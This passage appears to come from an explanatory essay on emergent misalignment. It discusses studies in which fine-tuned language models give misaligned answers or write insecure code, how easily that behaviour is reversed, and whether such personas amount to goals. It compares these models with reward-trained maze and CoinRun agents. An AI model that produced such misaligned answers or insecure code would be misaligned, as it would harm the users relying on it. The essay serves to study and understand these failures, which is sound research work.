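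The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with only about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code, so the original habit partly remained after the broader change was reversed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such recoveries, because its own nearly instant ones depended largely on differences in the length of the training answers.

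### A persona is not a goal

A model that answers as if it were 1880 is consistent about the period, but it isn't pursuing a goal by answering that way. The maze agents had to give up one object to reach another, so their choices could show what they were pursuing. Most tests of these language models score separate answers to separate questions, so they can't show whether a model would take a detour or give something up to maintain its apparent character.

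It is also unclear whether fine-tuning produces one coherent character with aims of its own. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found signs that harmful fine-tuning also made the personas a model could play cruder and less distinct.

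The clusters also have different origins. Any prototype the CoinRun agent stored would have come from features that were present when it earned rewards. The bird-name model acquired habits that its fine-tuning examples never contained, because of associations it had learned earlier. Early training also had lasting effects in maze agents, but those agents had been rewarded for reaching their first targets.

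An agent could be trained in the same two stages as the bird-name model. It would first learn, without any reward, to predict scenes in which blue doors usually stand beside waterfalls. It would then be rewarded for reaching blue doors in mazes that have no waterfalls. If it later went out of its way to reach a waterfall with no door nearby, it would have become attracted to something that usually accompanies its target but was never present when it was rewarded. Psychologists have used this design with animals and call it sensory preconditioning.
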